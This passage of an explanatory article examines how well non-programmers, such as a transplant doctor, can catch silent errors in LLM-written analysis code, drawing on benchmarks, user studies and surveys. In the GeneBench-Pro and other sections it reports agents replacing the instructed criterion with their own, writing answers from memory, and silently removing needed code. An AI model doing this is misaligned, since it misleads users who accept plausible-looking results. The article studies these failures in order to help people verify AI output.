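| OpenAI | Solves GeneBench-Pro problems, which require several statistical decisions | 37% of problems solved | GPT-6 Astra |

GeneBench-Pro is deliberately hard, so 37% is not an estimate for everyday analysis. Each problem has 3 to 13 points (median six) where a plausible wrong choice changes the answer. A model can therefore get most steps right and still usually reach a wrong final number. If it makes each of six independent choices correctly 85% of the time, it will get the whole problem right only about 38% of the time (0.85⁶ ≈ 0.38).

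Shaked and Nagisetty also had an LLM sort the agents' failures by type, but they did not compare its judgments with those of human experts. The most common failure was to return far too many or far too few results, such as a fixed number of top genes for every group. Agents also replaced the criterion in the instructions with their own. Some tested only a list of candidate genes they had written themselves instead of searching the whole dataset. Some wrote answers from memory, though this was rare except in xAI's Grok 4.3. If the sorting is right, many of these failures would look normal to a user, who asked for a list of genes and received a plausible one.

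The kidney doctor's request is closer to a BioDSBench task than to a whole genomics study, because it involves one table and a common method. But it is vaguer than any BioDSBench task. A current model would probably get a clearly described analysis of a clean spreadsheet right most of the time. Its success rate on a vague request about a messy spreadsheet is much harder to estimate.

### Three silent errors

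The following examples are invented, but each uses an ordinary line or two of Python. Suppose 45 of the doctor's 300 patients (15%) lost their transplanted kidney. The column `lost` contains 1 for these patients and 0 for the others.

The doctor also has a table of biopsies, with one row per biopsy, and asks the LLM to combine it with the table of patients before calculating the rate of kidney loss:

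```python
merged = patients.merge(biopsies, on="patient_id")
merged["lost"].mean()
```

The merged table has one row for every biopsy. If each patient who lost a kidney had three biopsies and everyone else had one, it has 45 × 3 + 255 = 390 rows, of which 135 belong to patients who lost a kidney. The code therefore reports a kidney-loss rate of 35% instead of 15%. The rate is too high because patients with failing kidneys have more biopsies. Any patient without a biopsy would also disappear from the table, again without a warning.

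Now suppose that 60 of the 300 patients moved away, so the doctor doesn't know what happened to their kidneys and leaves their cells in the `lost` column blank. The LLM writes:

```python
patients["lost"].sum() / len(patients)
```

The sum skips the blanks, but the denominator includes all 300 patients. The result is 45/300, or 15%, as if all 60 patients with missing outcomes still had working kidneys. Among the 240 patients with a known outcome, the rate is 18.75%. Neither figure accounts for how long the doctor followed each patient, as a survival analysis would.

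The last example drops patients because information about their donors is missing. The doctor, this time with all the outcomes recorded, wants to compare kidneys from living and deceased donors:

```python
patients.groupby("donor_type")["lost"].mean()
```

By default, this command leaves out rows with no donor type. Suppose 40 old records have no donor type, and 20 of the 45 losses were among those patients. The code prints one rate for living donors and one for deceased donors, as the doctor expected. But the two groups together now have 25 losses among 260 patients, so the overall rate has fallen from 15% to less than 10%.

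All three percentages are believable. The doctor might question the 35% if they know roughly how many of the clinic's transplants fail, but the errors behind the other two would be very hard to notice from the output alone.

### Business users who looked for flaws

Virk and Liu tested whether people can find flaws in an analysis when they don't have to read any code. Their first survey had ten participants from the US and UK who worked in marketing, sales or business development. All had a university degree and used marketing data at least once a month to make decisions.

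Each participant reviewed AI-written analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from an imaginary TV company. The eight tasks included finding the best price and explaining sudden peaks in sales. Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, wrote the code and an explanation of its methods and results. The researchers corrected the explanations where necessary so that each described the code accurately in plain language.

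The researchers also tried hard to make participants critical of the AI's work. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words and then list its shortcomings, including any omissions. They earned $8, and the three who did best received another $6.

Every analysis had at least one flaw that the researchers knew about. Several were serious enough to lead to a bad decision:

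- Asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, the AI tested only $1,000.
- Asked how the company could maximize sales, it also adjusted the number of times people saw competitors' online ads, which the company can't control.
- Asked what drives sales growth over several weeks, it compared sales only with marketing in the same week.

Participants did not find any flaw consistently. Many flaws were noticed by only one person, and some serious ones by nobody. Five of the ten saw that the AI had tested only one price. Most didn't mention that it had ignored the seasons when explaining peaks in sales, although spotting this takes marketing knowledge and no statistics. In the task on maximizing sales, all ten missed that the AI never considered spending more on advertising than the company had spent before.

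Virk and Liu's numbers allow a rough estimate of the overall detection rate, which they do not report. They count 79 flaws across all participants, of which 72.2% involved technical content, 33.3% involved marketing knowledge and 40.7% required neither (a flaw could fit more than one category). These percentages all correspond to whole numbers of flaws if the total is 54, but not if it is 79. If there were 54 different flaws and participants reported them 79 times in total, each person found about 15% of them on average (79 out of a possible 540). This rate partly reflects the study's broad definition of a flaw, which includes improvements that only one participant thought of.

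The study also doesn't report how often people raised false alarms. Some criticisms were wrong, such as one participant's claim that the AI should have used more data for testing its model than for training it. But every analysis had a flaw, so nobody had the chance to accept a flawless one. We can't tell whether the people who found the most flaws were the best judges or just the most willing to complain. The bonus may also have encouraged people to list more problems.

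Most of the flaws the participants found involved technical material, so they could evaluate at least some of it. They were better at spotting visible errors than omissions. Some discussed the method only in general terms, and one praised the idea of comparing two models without discussing how the AI had compared them.

Other participants wanted something more concrete than the AI gave them. In one task, the AI chose the model with the lower mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and actual sales), which was about 134 million. The square root, about 11,600, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as sales, but it is still of little use to someone who doesn't know the company's typical weekly sales. A chief marketing officer complained that nothing backed up the results and that participants were "just supposed to trust" them.

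People at work may do worse than this, because nobody tells them to look for mistakes or pays them for finding one. But they may do better because they know their own company and its figures, and Virk and Liu mention that familiar settings could help. With only ten participants, the experiment is too small to show how large either effect is.

### Separate steps and alternatives

In a second survey, the researchers tried to make the AI's decisions easier to notice by dividing each explanation into clearly separated steps. One version of each task also gave two plausible alternatives to each step, such as another way to measure a model's error. Eighteen new participants each reviewed four analyses with steps alone and four with alternatives as well, so nine people saw each version of each task.

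Separate steps seemed to help most with the price task. With them, eight of nine participants noticed that the AI had tested only one price, compared with five of ten in the first survey. But when the steps came with alternatives, only four of nine noticed. The alternatives may have distracted people from an otherwise obvious flaw, and two participants said the alternatives were too technical or too focused on methods.

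These differences are uncertain. If both versions of the second display worked equally well, a gap as large as eight of nine against four of nine would still occur by chance about 13% of the time. The second survey also used new AI responses, so its results are not strictly comparable with those of the first.

On four other tasks, participants who saw alternatives found by far the most flaws, even though the flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that alternatives may encourage people to think more critically in general, but they treat this as early evidence. Neither professional experience nor time spent explained why some people recognized when an alternative was better than the AI's choice and others didn't.

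Whether people notice an error therefore depends partly on how the AI presents its work. A person who misses a flaw in a paragraph may notice it in a list of steps. But the most successful display helped people notice a simple mismatch between what they asked for and what the AI did, which is easier to spot than a poor choice of statistical method.

### Beginners who misread the code

Users who can read some code can also look for mistakes in the code itself. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works for beginners. The participants were 32 students at Northeastern University in Boston who had completed one introductory data science course in Python and no other computing course.

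Each student worked through five short problems. For each problem, they read a description of what a function should do and predicted its output for three inputs. They then read LLM-written code for the same problem and predicted what it would actually output for those inputs. Half of the code was wrong, and the researchers reminded students that it might contain bugs.

One function should reverse every word in a list and then sort the words alphabetically. Given "ab" and "ca", it should reverse them to "ba" and "ac" and return "ac", "ba". A faulty version reverses the words again after sorting them, so it returns "ca", "ab". The function is only a few lines long, and the second reversal is even labeled in a comment.

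Students succeeded only if they got all three predictions right. They succeeded for 95 of 160 descriptions (59%) but only 52 of 160 pieces of code (32.5%). Even when they had understood the description, they succeeded in predicting the code's behavior only 42% of the time, compared with 18% when they had misunderstood it.

The 32 students did significantly worse on wrong code than on correct code. One reason is that many assumed the code worked. At least once, 29 of them gave the same output for the code as for the description when the code would have produced something else. Only three said that they had made this assumption. Because of it, the success rate on correct code may also overstate how well students understood the code, since someone who just repeats the answer from the description will be right whenever the code is correct.

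The 32.5% doesn't measure how often students noticed errors, because a student can see that code is wrong without being able to work out exactly what it will do. Half of the students described such a case. Ten of them could say precisely where the code departed from the description, while the other six knew that something was wrong but couldn't relate it to what the function should do. A justified suspicion would already be useful to a non-expert who only needs to decide whether to trust a script.

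Unfamiliar code was the most common difficulty. Eighteen students came across Python features they didn't know, and 13 didn't understand some of the ready-made functions in the code. The LLM tended to write compact code in the style of experienced programmers, while an introductory course teaches longer forms. Neither comments nor simpler code had a clear effect, though the experiment may have been too small to detect one.

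The code came from Code Llama, which was already old in 2026. Newer models may explain their work better, but they don't make their users better at reading Python. These students had taken a whole course in Python, so the kidney doctor would presumably find the forty lines harder to read than they would.

### Not understanding the code and not knowing the method

Users can miss an error because they can't follow the code or because they don't know that the method is wrong. The two experiments largely separate these problems. Zi and colleagues told students what each function should do, so the students mainly had difficulty understanding the code. Virk and Liu hid the code and made sure that the explanations were accurate, so the errors participants missed were flaws in the approach. The kidney doctor could have both problems.

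Who can help depends on whether the error is in the code or in the choice of statistical method. A colleague who programs in Python would probably notice that merging the biopsy table repeats some patients, but might find nothing wrong with a script that correctly applies an unsuitable statistical method.

Li and Ho describe such a case, in which the task is to estimate how a treatment affects the time until an event in patients with different genes. Whether patients start treatment depends on a biomarker, such as a blood test, and treatment then changes that biomarker. GPT-5.5 fitted a Cox model, the usual method for calculating hazard ratios, and adjusted for patients' age, sex and initial severity. This ignores that patients who start treatment may already be getting worse. Adding the later biomarker values to the model can also distort the estimate, because it may remove part of the treatment's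 real effect.

The newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose a more suitable method. It excluded 818 patients who had already been on the treatment and weighted the rest according to how likely they were to start treatment given their current biomarker. A doctor could read and understand every line of the older model's script without finding a programming mistake. To object, the doctor would have to know why an ordinary Cox model doesn't work here.

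Another of their problems turns on a wrong denominator. The agent must estimate a couple's risk of conceiving a child with a genetic disease that occurs only if both parents are carriers. One partner has had a negative test, which sometimes misses carriers:

risk = chance that the tested partner is still a carrier × chance that the other partner is a carrier × 1/4

The correct risk is 0.00277 and the first partner's chance of being a carrier is 0.0396, so the second partner's chance must be about 28%. The instructions say that the second partner could be anyone on a full list of potential partners, but only some people on that list have test results, and they are not typical of the rest. Code that uses only the tested people runs normally but calculates the risk for a partner from that group instead of from the full list. If 35% of the tested people were carriers, the calculated risk would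 be 0.00347, which is 25% too high.

Li and Ho found that agents often spot a warning sign in the data but don't change the analysis. Similarly, in the eye-disease study described earlier, the accompanying text called a finding paradoxical without explaining it. Someone who knows the method may be able to act on such a remark even without reading the code, but a non-expert may take it as an interesting result.

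People with the right knowledge can find silent errors, at least when they have time and full documentation. Eleven experts reviewed 84 draft problems for GeneBench-Pro, with access to the data, the design and the intended solutions. One noticed that the simulated correlation between parents' and children's genetic scores was only 0.38, and traced the error to a faulty formula. The correlation should have been about 0.5 or higher, because children inherit half of their genes from each parent. Another reviewer found that the official solution to a different problem did not correctly implement its intended method.

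These reviews were not an experiment and don't show how many errors the experts missed. It helped that the first reviewer knew roughly what the number should have been. The reviewers' corrections show that even people who design difficult statistical problems for a living can write incorrect analysis code.

Knowing the method can help users prevent errors as well as notice them. When Wang and colleagues gave an LLM human-written, step-by-step instructions for each analysis, it solved 56.6% of tasks, compared with 35.3% without them. More general hints, such as which column identifies a patient, helped much less. A doctor who can specify which patients to include, what counts as losing a kidney and how to handle patients who leave the study can therefore make a wrong analysis less likely without reading any Python. If the doctor can't specify these things, the choices are left to the model,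 and the doctor may not recognize a wrong one even when it is clearly explained.

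## How users check AI-written code, from observation and surveys

Experiments using code with known flaws measure how many errors people find. Researchers have studied how people check code by watching them work, reading their chat logs and surveying them.

### What analysts did when researchers watched

For *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 people at a large software company check analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter, a ChatGPT tool that writes and runs Python code. All had experience with data analysis, but 11 worked mainly in spreadsheets, and 13 could write simple programs at best.

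The researchers gave participants the questions and told them that an intern had asked the AI each one and was unsure about the answer. Participants could read the AI's explanation, open its code, and sort and filter the data tables from each stage of the analysis, but they couldn't ask the AI anything. Eight of the ten analyses were wrong. To find how many items bought in November had been returned, the AI added up the returned units instead of counting different products. When looking for the five Nivea products with the best ratings, it missed those listed under the brand "Nivea Men".

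Participants made 52 checks. In 41, they began by trying to work out what the AI had done, reading its explanation or code and often looking at the data for support. They noticed a possible problem that still needed investigating 31 times, and in 17 of those cases they then turned mainly to the data to see whether it made sense.

Checking in this order is risky because someone who examines the data closely only after the procedure looks wrong may never do so if the explanation sounds reasonable. The researchers' counts imply that in at least 5 of the 39 checks of a wrong analysis, the participant never noticed a problem.

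Users who check an AI's answer against the data can still miss an error if they rely on the AI's method to work out what the answer should be. In the November task, one participant went through the original table and used the AI's explanation and code to work out the expected answer. It matched the AI's result, so they concluded that the AI was right. But the mistake was in the explanation and code, so the participant's expected answer contained it too.

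Some participants noticed problems because they knew something about the subject. One thought that 2,800 flights in a day seemed like a lot, and another knew that *Jurassic World* is not a Bollywood film, neither of which required knowing Python. Rules of thumb were less dependable. One participant said they would feel confident if a table's percentages added up to 100. The AI's percentages in that task did add up to 100, but across the languages within each genre of film instead of across the genres within each language, so the wrong table would have passed this check.

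People also started with what they were used to. Two software engineers wanted to review the code, while people with a background in finance or large datasets tended to look at the tables. One participant who had never used Python planned the steps in SQL, a language for querying databases, and compared that plan with the AI's explanation. Several who couldn't follow the code were less confident in their conclusions. One avoided the intermediate tables because they couldn't tell whether the code had produced those tables correctly.

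The researchers had warned participants about possible mistakes and put one in the practice task, so participants were probably more suspicious than usual. The data was also unfamiliar to them. The kidney doctor knows the clinic's patients much better, but may have no particular reason to look for a mistake.

### Settings the user never chose

For *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien interviewed 14 scientists and collected chat logs from ten of them. Such logs can reveal mistakes that the user wasn't looking for. Eleven of the scientists said they ran the code and inspected the output, usually by looking over the values or the size of a table. Four relied on the model's explanations, and one of them accepted an unfamiliar function because ChatGPT "gave a good paragraph about it". A good explanation is weak evidence that the function is right, since a model can also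 describe the wrong function convincingly.

Most of the 14 were confident that they could judge the code. O'Brien did not set out to look for missed problems, but found three cases in which someone had missed one. In one case, a psychology PhD student with six years of programming experience asked ChatGPT to turn the methods section of a paper into code. The program had to make every value of a signal positive, smooth the signal by averaging over a short window, and merge bursts of activity that were close together. ChatGPT wrote about 40 lines that worked, but the smoothing window was twice the intended length. Another block carried the comment "merge close bursts" but would not have merged any. The student noticed nothing unusual until the interviewer asked.

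A longer averaging window can merge two bursts into one, as an invented example shows. Suppose the signal, after negative values are made positive, is 0, 0, 8, 8, 0, 0, 8, 8, 0, 0, with everything before the start treated as 0, and a burst is any stretch where the smoothed signal is above 3. If the code averages each value with the one before it, the result is 0, 0, 4, 8, 4, 0, 4, 8, 4, 0, which has two bursts. If it averages each value with the three before it, the result is 0, 0, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, which has only one.

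The failure to merge has the opposite effect because it leaves nearby bursts separate. The two errors could partly cancel out, making the total look normal.

The student could have caught the first error by comparing the number in the code with the number in the paper. Often the user has no number to compare against. If the kidney doctor asks for an analysis that excludes patients with very short follow-up, the model has to pick a cutoff, such as 30 or 90 days, and the doctor can't tell from the hazard ratio which one it picked.

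In the second case, a researcher asked ChatGPT which of two pieces of code to use to check that participants in an online study were paying attention. ChatGPT recommended one for its style and error handling, although the two did different things. One told participants to turn up the volume and try again, while the other didn't mention the volume and allowed up to two more attempts before moving on.

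In the third, ChatGPT added a feature to a camera data-collection script of about 250 lines but removed the part that turned the cameras on. The researcher found out the next day because there were no data from the night. A missing night of data is easier to notice than a window of the wrong length, which still produces a full set of results.

O'Brien can't say how often such cases occur, because participants chose which logs to share. But finding three among 14 people suggests they are not rare.

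### What researchers said they did

O'Brien and colleagues later asked a much larger group the same question. In the summer of 2025, researchers who program, nearly all in the US, each described one recent task for which they had used an AI tool and how they decided the output was acceptable. The team could classify 506 of the 527 accounts. Of those 506, 52.8% mentioned running the code, 22.5% inspecting its output, 19.4% reading the code and 16.2% looking at a plot. Only 2.8% mentioned automated tests and 2.0% review by another person. About half described only one kind of check.

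These figures are minimums, because the team counted only what people wrote. If someone reported looking at a plot, the team did not count them as having run the code, though they must have run it. The team did count "I tested it" as running the code, since scientists rarely use the phrase to mean an automated test.

The team distinguishes checks that stay within the exchange between the user and the AI from checks that bring in independent evidence. The first kind includes running the code, looking at the output and asking the same AI for an explanation. The second includes doing a hand calculation, comparing with an earlier result and asking a colleague, any of which can contradict the AI. At most 113 of the 506 accounts (22%) mention independent evidence, a figure that adds up the accounts mentioning documentation or published work, an earlier result, a hand calculation, a test suite or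 another person.

How people checked depended on the task:

| Task | Accounts | Running the code was the only check | More than one kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 88 | 35% | 38% |
| Data handling | 121 | 21% | About half |
| Statistical analysis | 55 | 13% | 51% |
| Mathematical or scientific computing | 59 | 12% | 58% |

Running the code is a natural test of a repair, because the user wants an error message to go away. But the message can disappear because the AI changed something it should have left alone, and O'Brien and colleagues couldn't tell from the accounts how often this happened. For plots, 56 of 100 accounts mentioned looking at the figure. Looking is a good way to check a color or a label, but it won't show that the code left out 40 patients before drawing the figure.

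Respondents had programmed for a median of six years, and their experience made little difference to the checks they described. Those who mentioned reading the code were not significantly more or less experienced than the others, and the number of checks people described had almost no correlation with their years of programming (−0.03).

More experienced people were somewhat more confident that they could evaluate the AI's output (the correlation between experience and confidence was 0.17). People with less than about four years of programming experience tended to trust the AI's ability to do the task more than their own, while people with more experience tended to trust their own ability more.

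But people's confidence in their evaluation was not reliably linked to how they had checked, or to how many checks they described. It was more closely linked to their confidence in the AI tool (0.33) and in their own ability to do the task alone (0.30). The written answers may have been too brief to reveal a link with checking, or trust in the tool may partly take the place of checking. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, so for now a colleague's confidence is not much of a guide to how they checked.

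### Surveys that compare levels of experience

Everyone in that survey could program at least a little. Fawzy and colleagues also recruited people with no programming training, and asked everyone how often they check AI-generated code before using it. About 45% of the 54 professionals (24 or 25 people) answered "always". A similar share of the novices answered "often". Non-developers were more likely to choose the lower frequencies, and were the only group in which anyone answered "never".

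On a separate question, though, the median non-developer agreed that they test or review the code carefully before using it, as did the median novice and the median professional. The three groups did not differ significantly on five of the seven such questions. The median respondent in each group also agreed that they run the code once to see if it works, so some people may regard a single run as a careful test.

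The groups differed more in what they did after something went wrong. Non-developers were more likely than professionals to prompt the AI again instead of debugging. They were also more likely than both other groups to give up on debugging because they couldn't understand the code.

Fawzy and colleagues then adjusted for how long people had used AI for coding, how many hours a week they used it, and how much they coded without it. With these adjustments, a person's group no longer significantly predicted how often they checked, prompted again or gave up. People who coded more without AI still checked more often.

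Being a professional may still make a difference. Adjusting for time spent writing code without AI removes much of the contrast between the groups, since 46% of the non-developers never wrote code that way and about half of the professionals did so for at least 11 hours a week. The adjusted estimate is also very uncertain. Professionals' odds of checking more often were 1.4 times those of non-developers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.34.

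Latif and colleagues found a much sharper difference in how carefully their 116 respondents checked AI-generated code. Of these respondents, 89 were software engineers or developers, 13 were students, and the rest included teachers, managers and data scientists. Only one couldn't code. A quarter said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Another 45% said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% said they skimmed it or ran it immediately.

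The percentages for each level of experience correspond to 8 thorough readers among the 72 people with up to seven years of programming (11%) and 21 among the 41 with eight or more (51%). The share hardly changed with experience up to seven years.

### Does experience change checking?

O'Brien and colleagues found almost no effect of experience, Fawzy and colleagues found an effect on some questions, and Latif and colleagues found a jump at eight years of experience. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between O'Brien and colleagues' result and Latif and colleagues'. More than a tenth of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents, and probably about a third, had programmed for eight years or more. If half of this group had mentioned reading the code and only a tenth of the other respondents had, those who mentioned it would have been clearly more experienced on average than those who didn't.

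Differences in the questions explain part of the disagreement. O'Brien and colleagues asked an open question about one occasion, while Latif and colleagues gave people a list of methods to tick. The researchers in the first survey also answered separate questions about their usual programming practices, which allows a comparison:

| Practice | Researchers, in their account of one AI task | The same researchers, as a regular practice | Latif and colleagues' respondents, from a list |
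|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | 2.8% | 28.7% | 26.7% |
| Review by another person | 2.0% | 33.6% | 20.7% |

The middle column covers all of the researchers' programming, with or without AI. Even so, most of the apparent gap between scientists and developers disappears when both groups describe their general habits. The 2.8% figure is therefore the share of scientists who mentioned a test when describing a single task, not the share who use tests.

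Question wording also affects what the surveys show about experience. A beginner who skims the code and a veteran who studies every line can both write "I read the code", and O'Brien and colleagues would classify them the same way. Latif and colleagues asked how thoroughly people read the code, and Fawzy and colleagues' clearest question about checking was how often people did it. The survey results are compatible if experience affects how often and how carefully people check more than it affects which method they name.

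The two studies also sampled different populations. Fawzy and colleagues included non-developers, whom O'Brien and colleagues left out, and much of the contrast in Fawzy and colleagues' survey was between non-developers and everyone else. Novices and professionals did not differ significantly in how often they prompted again or gave up on debugging. Without the non-developers, those results would look more like O'Brien and colleagues'.

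Eight years of programming also means something different for a software engineer than for a biologist. The engineer has probably spent much of that time reading other people's code. Scientists often turn to AI because they are switching to a language or library they don't know well, as did many of those interviewed for *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, so even a scientist with decades of experience may be almost a beginner at the task. One interviewee with 22 years of programming experience still found Python's rules for when to use round, square or curly brackets unintuitive.

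Observation supports the idea that familiarity with the task affects how developers check code. Among the developers Huang and colleagues watched, everyone who reviewed every change was working within their expertise, including one with only three years of experience. Another developer, with nine years, was working on something unfamiliar and didn't necessarily read the code. This comparison involves only two people, who chose their own tasks, but it shows that years of experience can be a poor guide to how someone will check code on a given day.

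People may also check more when a mistake would have worse consequences. In Fawzy and colleagues' survey, 69% of professionals used AI-generated code for paid work, compared with 28% of non-developers, who more often used it for hobbies. Someone making a game for fun has less reason to check than someone who has to deliver a product. To separate the effect of consequences from the effect of skill, researchers would have to give every group the same task with the same consequences.

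On balance, the evidence suggests that experience has some effect, mostly on how thoroughly people check and what they can do when something fails. The kidney doctor has a strong reason to be careful but can't read the code, and none of these surveys has separate results for people in that position.

### What self-reports leave out

A survey answer can't show whether a check could have found the error. The student with the wrong smoothing window could truthfully have said that the code ran and the output looked fine. People also can't report errors they never discovered, so someone whose checks miss everything may believe the checks work until a mistake causes a visible problem.

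People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are, or forget what they did. Fawzy and colleagues asked 96 of their respondents twice, about four weeks apart, whether they were non-developers, novices or professionals, and even to this question 25 gave a different answer the second time.

Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build a small application. Some read every file before running anything, while others didn't read the code and judged the program by what appeared on the screen. One developer who didn't read the code stopped the AI when its reasoning went wrong, but later couldn't find a small bug in the finished code. Two other people gave reasons for not checking code, which a list of checking methods would miss. One participant accepted code they doubted because they had already paid for the AI to generate it and didn't want to waste the money. A survey respondent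 wrote that they merged a change after only skimming it because "the confident tone did the reviewing for me".

Project files can show whether tests exist without relying on anyone's memory. In *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026) searched 335 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub whose creators described them as vibe-coded, and found test files in 177 (52.8%). The same percentage of researchers mentioned running their code, but the two figures are unrelated.

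Vibe-coded projects seem about as likely to have tests as other small projects. The share with tests was 52.8%, compared with 57.0% in a control group of projects with similar languages, ages, sizes and popularity, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among popular projects, the share was about 90%.

The share is also rising quickly, from 18% of the projects created in February and March 2025 to 72% of those created in October and November 2026. Hora and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that agents now often write and run tests without being asked. If that is the main reason, the increase reflects a change in the tools, and we can learn little from it about whether users are more careful. That change would also limit what we can learn from the researchers' accounts from 2025, when few of them used agents.

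A test file doesn't show that anyone runs the tests or reads the results. Only 101 of the 335 projects (30%) had any mention of tests in a configuration file for automatic building and checking. Hora and colleagues did not assess the quality of the tests, and they counted only published projects that their creators had labeled as vibe-coded. A doctor's one-off analysis script would probably not appear in such a collection.

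Tests that an agent writes can also repeat its misunderstanding. In the earlier example of four transplant patients, code that misread one column gave 25% instead of the correct 37.5%. If the agent misreads the column in the same way when it writes the test, the test will check for 25% and the faulty code will pass.

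## Checks that do not depend on the user reading the code

A test can catch a misreading of the data only if its expected result comes from a source other than the code being tested, such as the clinic's records, invented data with a known answer, or a second program. The kidney doctor can do several such checks without reading Python. The table roughly estimates who could do each check on the forty lines and what it would require.

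| Check | Who can do it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare counts with the clinic's records | The doctor | Minutes |
| Write test cases for the whole analysis | Someone who can work out the right answers, usually a statistician | Hours |
| Send error messages back to the LLM | Anyone | Minutes |
| Score predictions on held-back patients | The doctor, with a colleague who keeps the outcomes hidden | An hour or two, and fewer patients to build the model from |
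| Run the code on simulated patients | The doctor for simple cases, a statistician for realistic ones | An hour to several days |
| Compare with a second program | The doctor with another LLM, or a programmer | Under an hour with an LLM, a day or more with a programmer |
| Ask a statistician to review the analysis | A statistician | Hours |
| Ask another AI to review the code | Anyone | Minutes, plus time spent on false alarms |

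### Test cases from someone who knows the answer

Wang and colleagues worked out the answers themselves, then wrote tests that require counts to match exactly but allow averages to differ slightly. The tests for tables check the table's size and some summary figures for each column, so code that assigned the right values to the wrong patients could still pass.

The doctor knows that the clinic has 300 transplant patients and that 45 of them lost the kidney, but not what the hazard ratio should be. The doctor can ask the LLM to print how many patients and losses went into each result. This would expose two of the three silent errors described earlier, because the merged table has 390 rows and the two donor groups add up to only 260 patients. It would miss the third error because the total is still 300 when the code treats 60 patients with unknown outcomes as if their kidneys still worked.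 To catch that error, the doctor would have to ask how many outcomes are blank.

Other tests check conditions that any correct output must meet. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Eliminating QC Programming Duplication Through Claude AI-Assisted Independent Code Generation*, had Claude write programs that prepare clinical trial data. They ran 13 of these tests, such as whether any patient's treatment ended before it started. The programs passed all 13, but one variable, which assigned clinic visits to time points in the trial, matched the validated data in only 90.9% of records. None of the tests covered that variable.

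It also helps to check that the tests run. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Sabry (2026) repeated an earlier study and found that the earlier study's published code never ran the tests for one of its benchmarks. The doctor can check for this by changing an expected value from 300 to 301. If the test still passes, it isn't checking that value.

### Error messages and retries

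In the repair experiment described earlier, Wang and colleagues' LLMs could use test results as well as error logs. Five rounds of repair raised the share of solved tasks by about 20 percentage points on average, with most of the gain in the first two rounds, though the paper's abstract gives a smaller gain, from 34.3% to 45.5%. Many repaired programs still failed a test. The kidney doctor has only error messages and printouts to send back, not test results.

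Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, measured what error messages contribute without test results. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs for 30 questions about European statistics, such as the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates. It answered each question three times under each of four conditions:

| What the model received | Programs that ran | Correct answers |
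|---|---|---|
| The question | 78.9% | 27.8% |
| The question and a description of the data | 76.7% | 51.1% |
| The same, plus up to two repairs using error messages | 100% | 76.7% |
| The same, plus up to two new attempts without error messages | 96.7% | 76.7% |

Retrying with error messages produced no more correct answers than retrying without them, although the experiment was too small to rule out a difference of about 12 points in either direction. A program was retried only if it broke a safety rule, crashed or produced output in the wrong format. A wrong number in the right format did not trigger a retry, so even when every program ran, 23.3% of the answers were wrong without raising an error.

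Retrying may also look more useful here than elsewhere, since 15 of the 90 single attempts with a data description failed only because the program loaded a module that the experiment's safety rules banned.

The description of the data by itself cut the number of answers that used the wrong selection of data from 39 to 4. A doctor can write a similar description without programming, by explaining what each column means, which codes it uses and what a blank cell stands for.

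Feedback based on a wrong statement of the task can also mislead a model. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, built a checker that works out which equations a simulation program solves and compares them with the intended ones. When the model had misread the request and so got the intended equations wrong, the checker's feedback could carry the mistake into the repaired code. The feedback was then less useful than having the model check itself, but it became more useful as the researchers corrected the equations.

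### Scores on held-back data

Predictions are easier to check than most analyses because the right answers are in the data. A researcher can hide some patients' outcomes, have the code predict them, and count the mistakes. Kaggle, a website for data science contests, ranks its entrants this way.

In *Evaluating large language models in biomedical data science challenges*, Ma and Ji (2025) had 33 graduate students at Duke University enter six Kaggle contests with OpenAI's o1 or o3 model. The tasks included predicting obesity risk and the outcome of liver disease. The students could instruct the model only in ordinary language and had to submit its code unchanged. Some may well have known how to program, since this was a biostatistics course, but the rules kept them from using that skill.

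About 95% of the submissions produced valid predictions. Most ranked between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the human entrants, often with scores close to the best. Students did significantly better when they told the model to improve its solution without saying how. Pasting in error messages or suggesting methods made no significant difference. In six harder contests, with data such as medical images and brain signals, o3 beat only about 20% of the human entrants. Newer models would probably do better. Ma and Ji had no group of students who worked without an LLM, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the models helped.

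Someone who can't read code can still compare the scores of two scripts and pick the one that predicts better. But a good score doesn't guarantee a useful model. A script that predicts kidney loss from whether the patient has returned to dialysis would score very well, although patients return to dialysis because the kidney has already failed.

Mistakes in dividing the data can also inflate the score. If the doctor's script merges in the biopsies and then holds back some of the rows for testing, the same patient can appear in both the training and the test data. Kaggle prevents this mistake by dividing the data for entrants and keeping the test outcomes secret. A colleague could do the same for the doctor.

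Most research questions have no known answer to check a result against. Each patient's record shows whether the kidney failed, but not the true effect of diabetes on kidney loss. The doctor could hold back 60 patients and calculate their hazard ratio separately, but this would only produce a second estimate from the same code, which would repeat any mistake such as misreading a column.

### Simulated patients with a known treatment effect

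With simulated data, the user decides what the right answer is. Suppose the doctor wants to know whether a new drug protects transplanted kidneys. The LLM's script merges the table of patients with the table of biopsies, then compares the share of kidneys lost with and without the drug. In a separate conversation, the doctor asks an LLM to invent 100,000 patients:

- Half of them receive the drug.
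- The kidney fails in 20% of untreated patients and 10% of treated patients.
- Patients whose kidney fails have three biopsies, and all others have one.

The risk ratio, which is the treated patients' risk divided by the untreated patients' risk, should be 10% / 20% = 0.50. The faulty merge creates one row for every biopsy, so the script calculates:

untreated: 30,000 / (30,000 + 40,000) = 42.9%

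treated: 15,000 / (15,000 + 45,000) = 25.0%

risk ratio: 25.0% / 42.9% = 0.58

The doctor can see that something is wrong because the script prints 0.58 instead of 0.50, and 42.9% instead of 20%. After the LLM changes the script, the doctor can run it again on the same invented patients.

With only 300 patients, half of them treated, chance alone could easily put the estimated ratio between about 0.28 and 0.89, so 0.58 would not look suspicious. With 100,000 patients, a correct script should print a ratio between 0.48 and 0.52.

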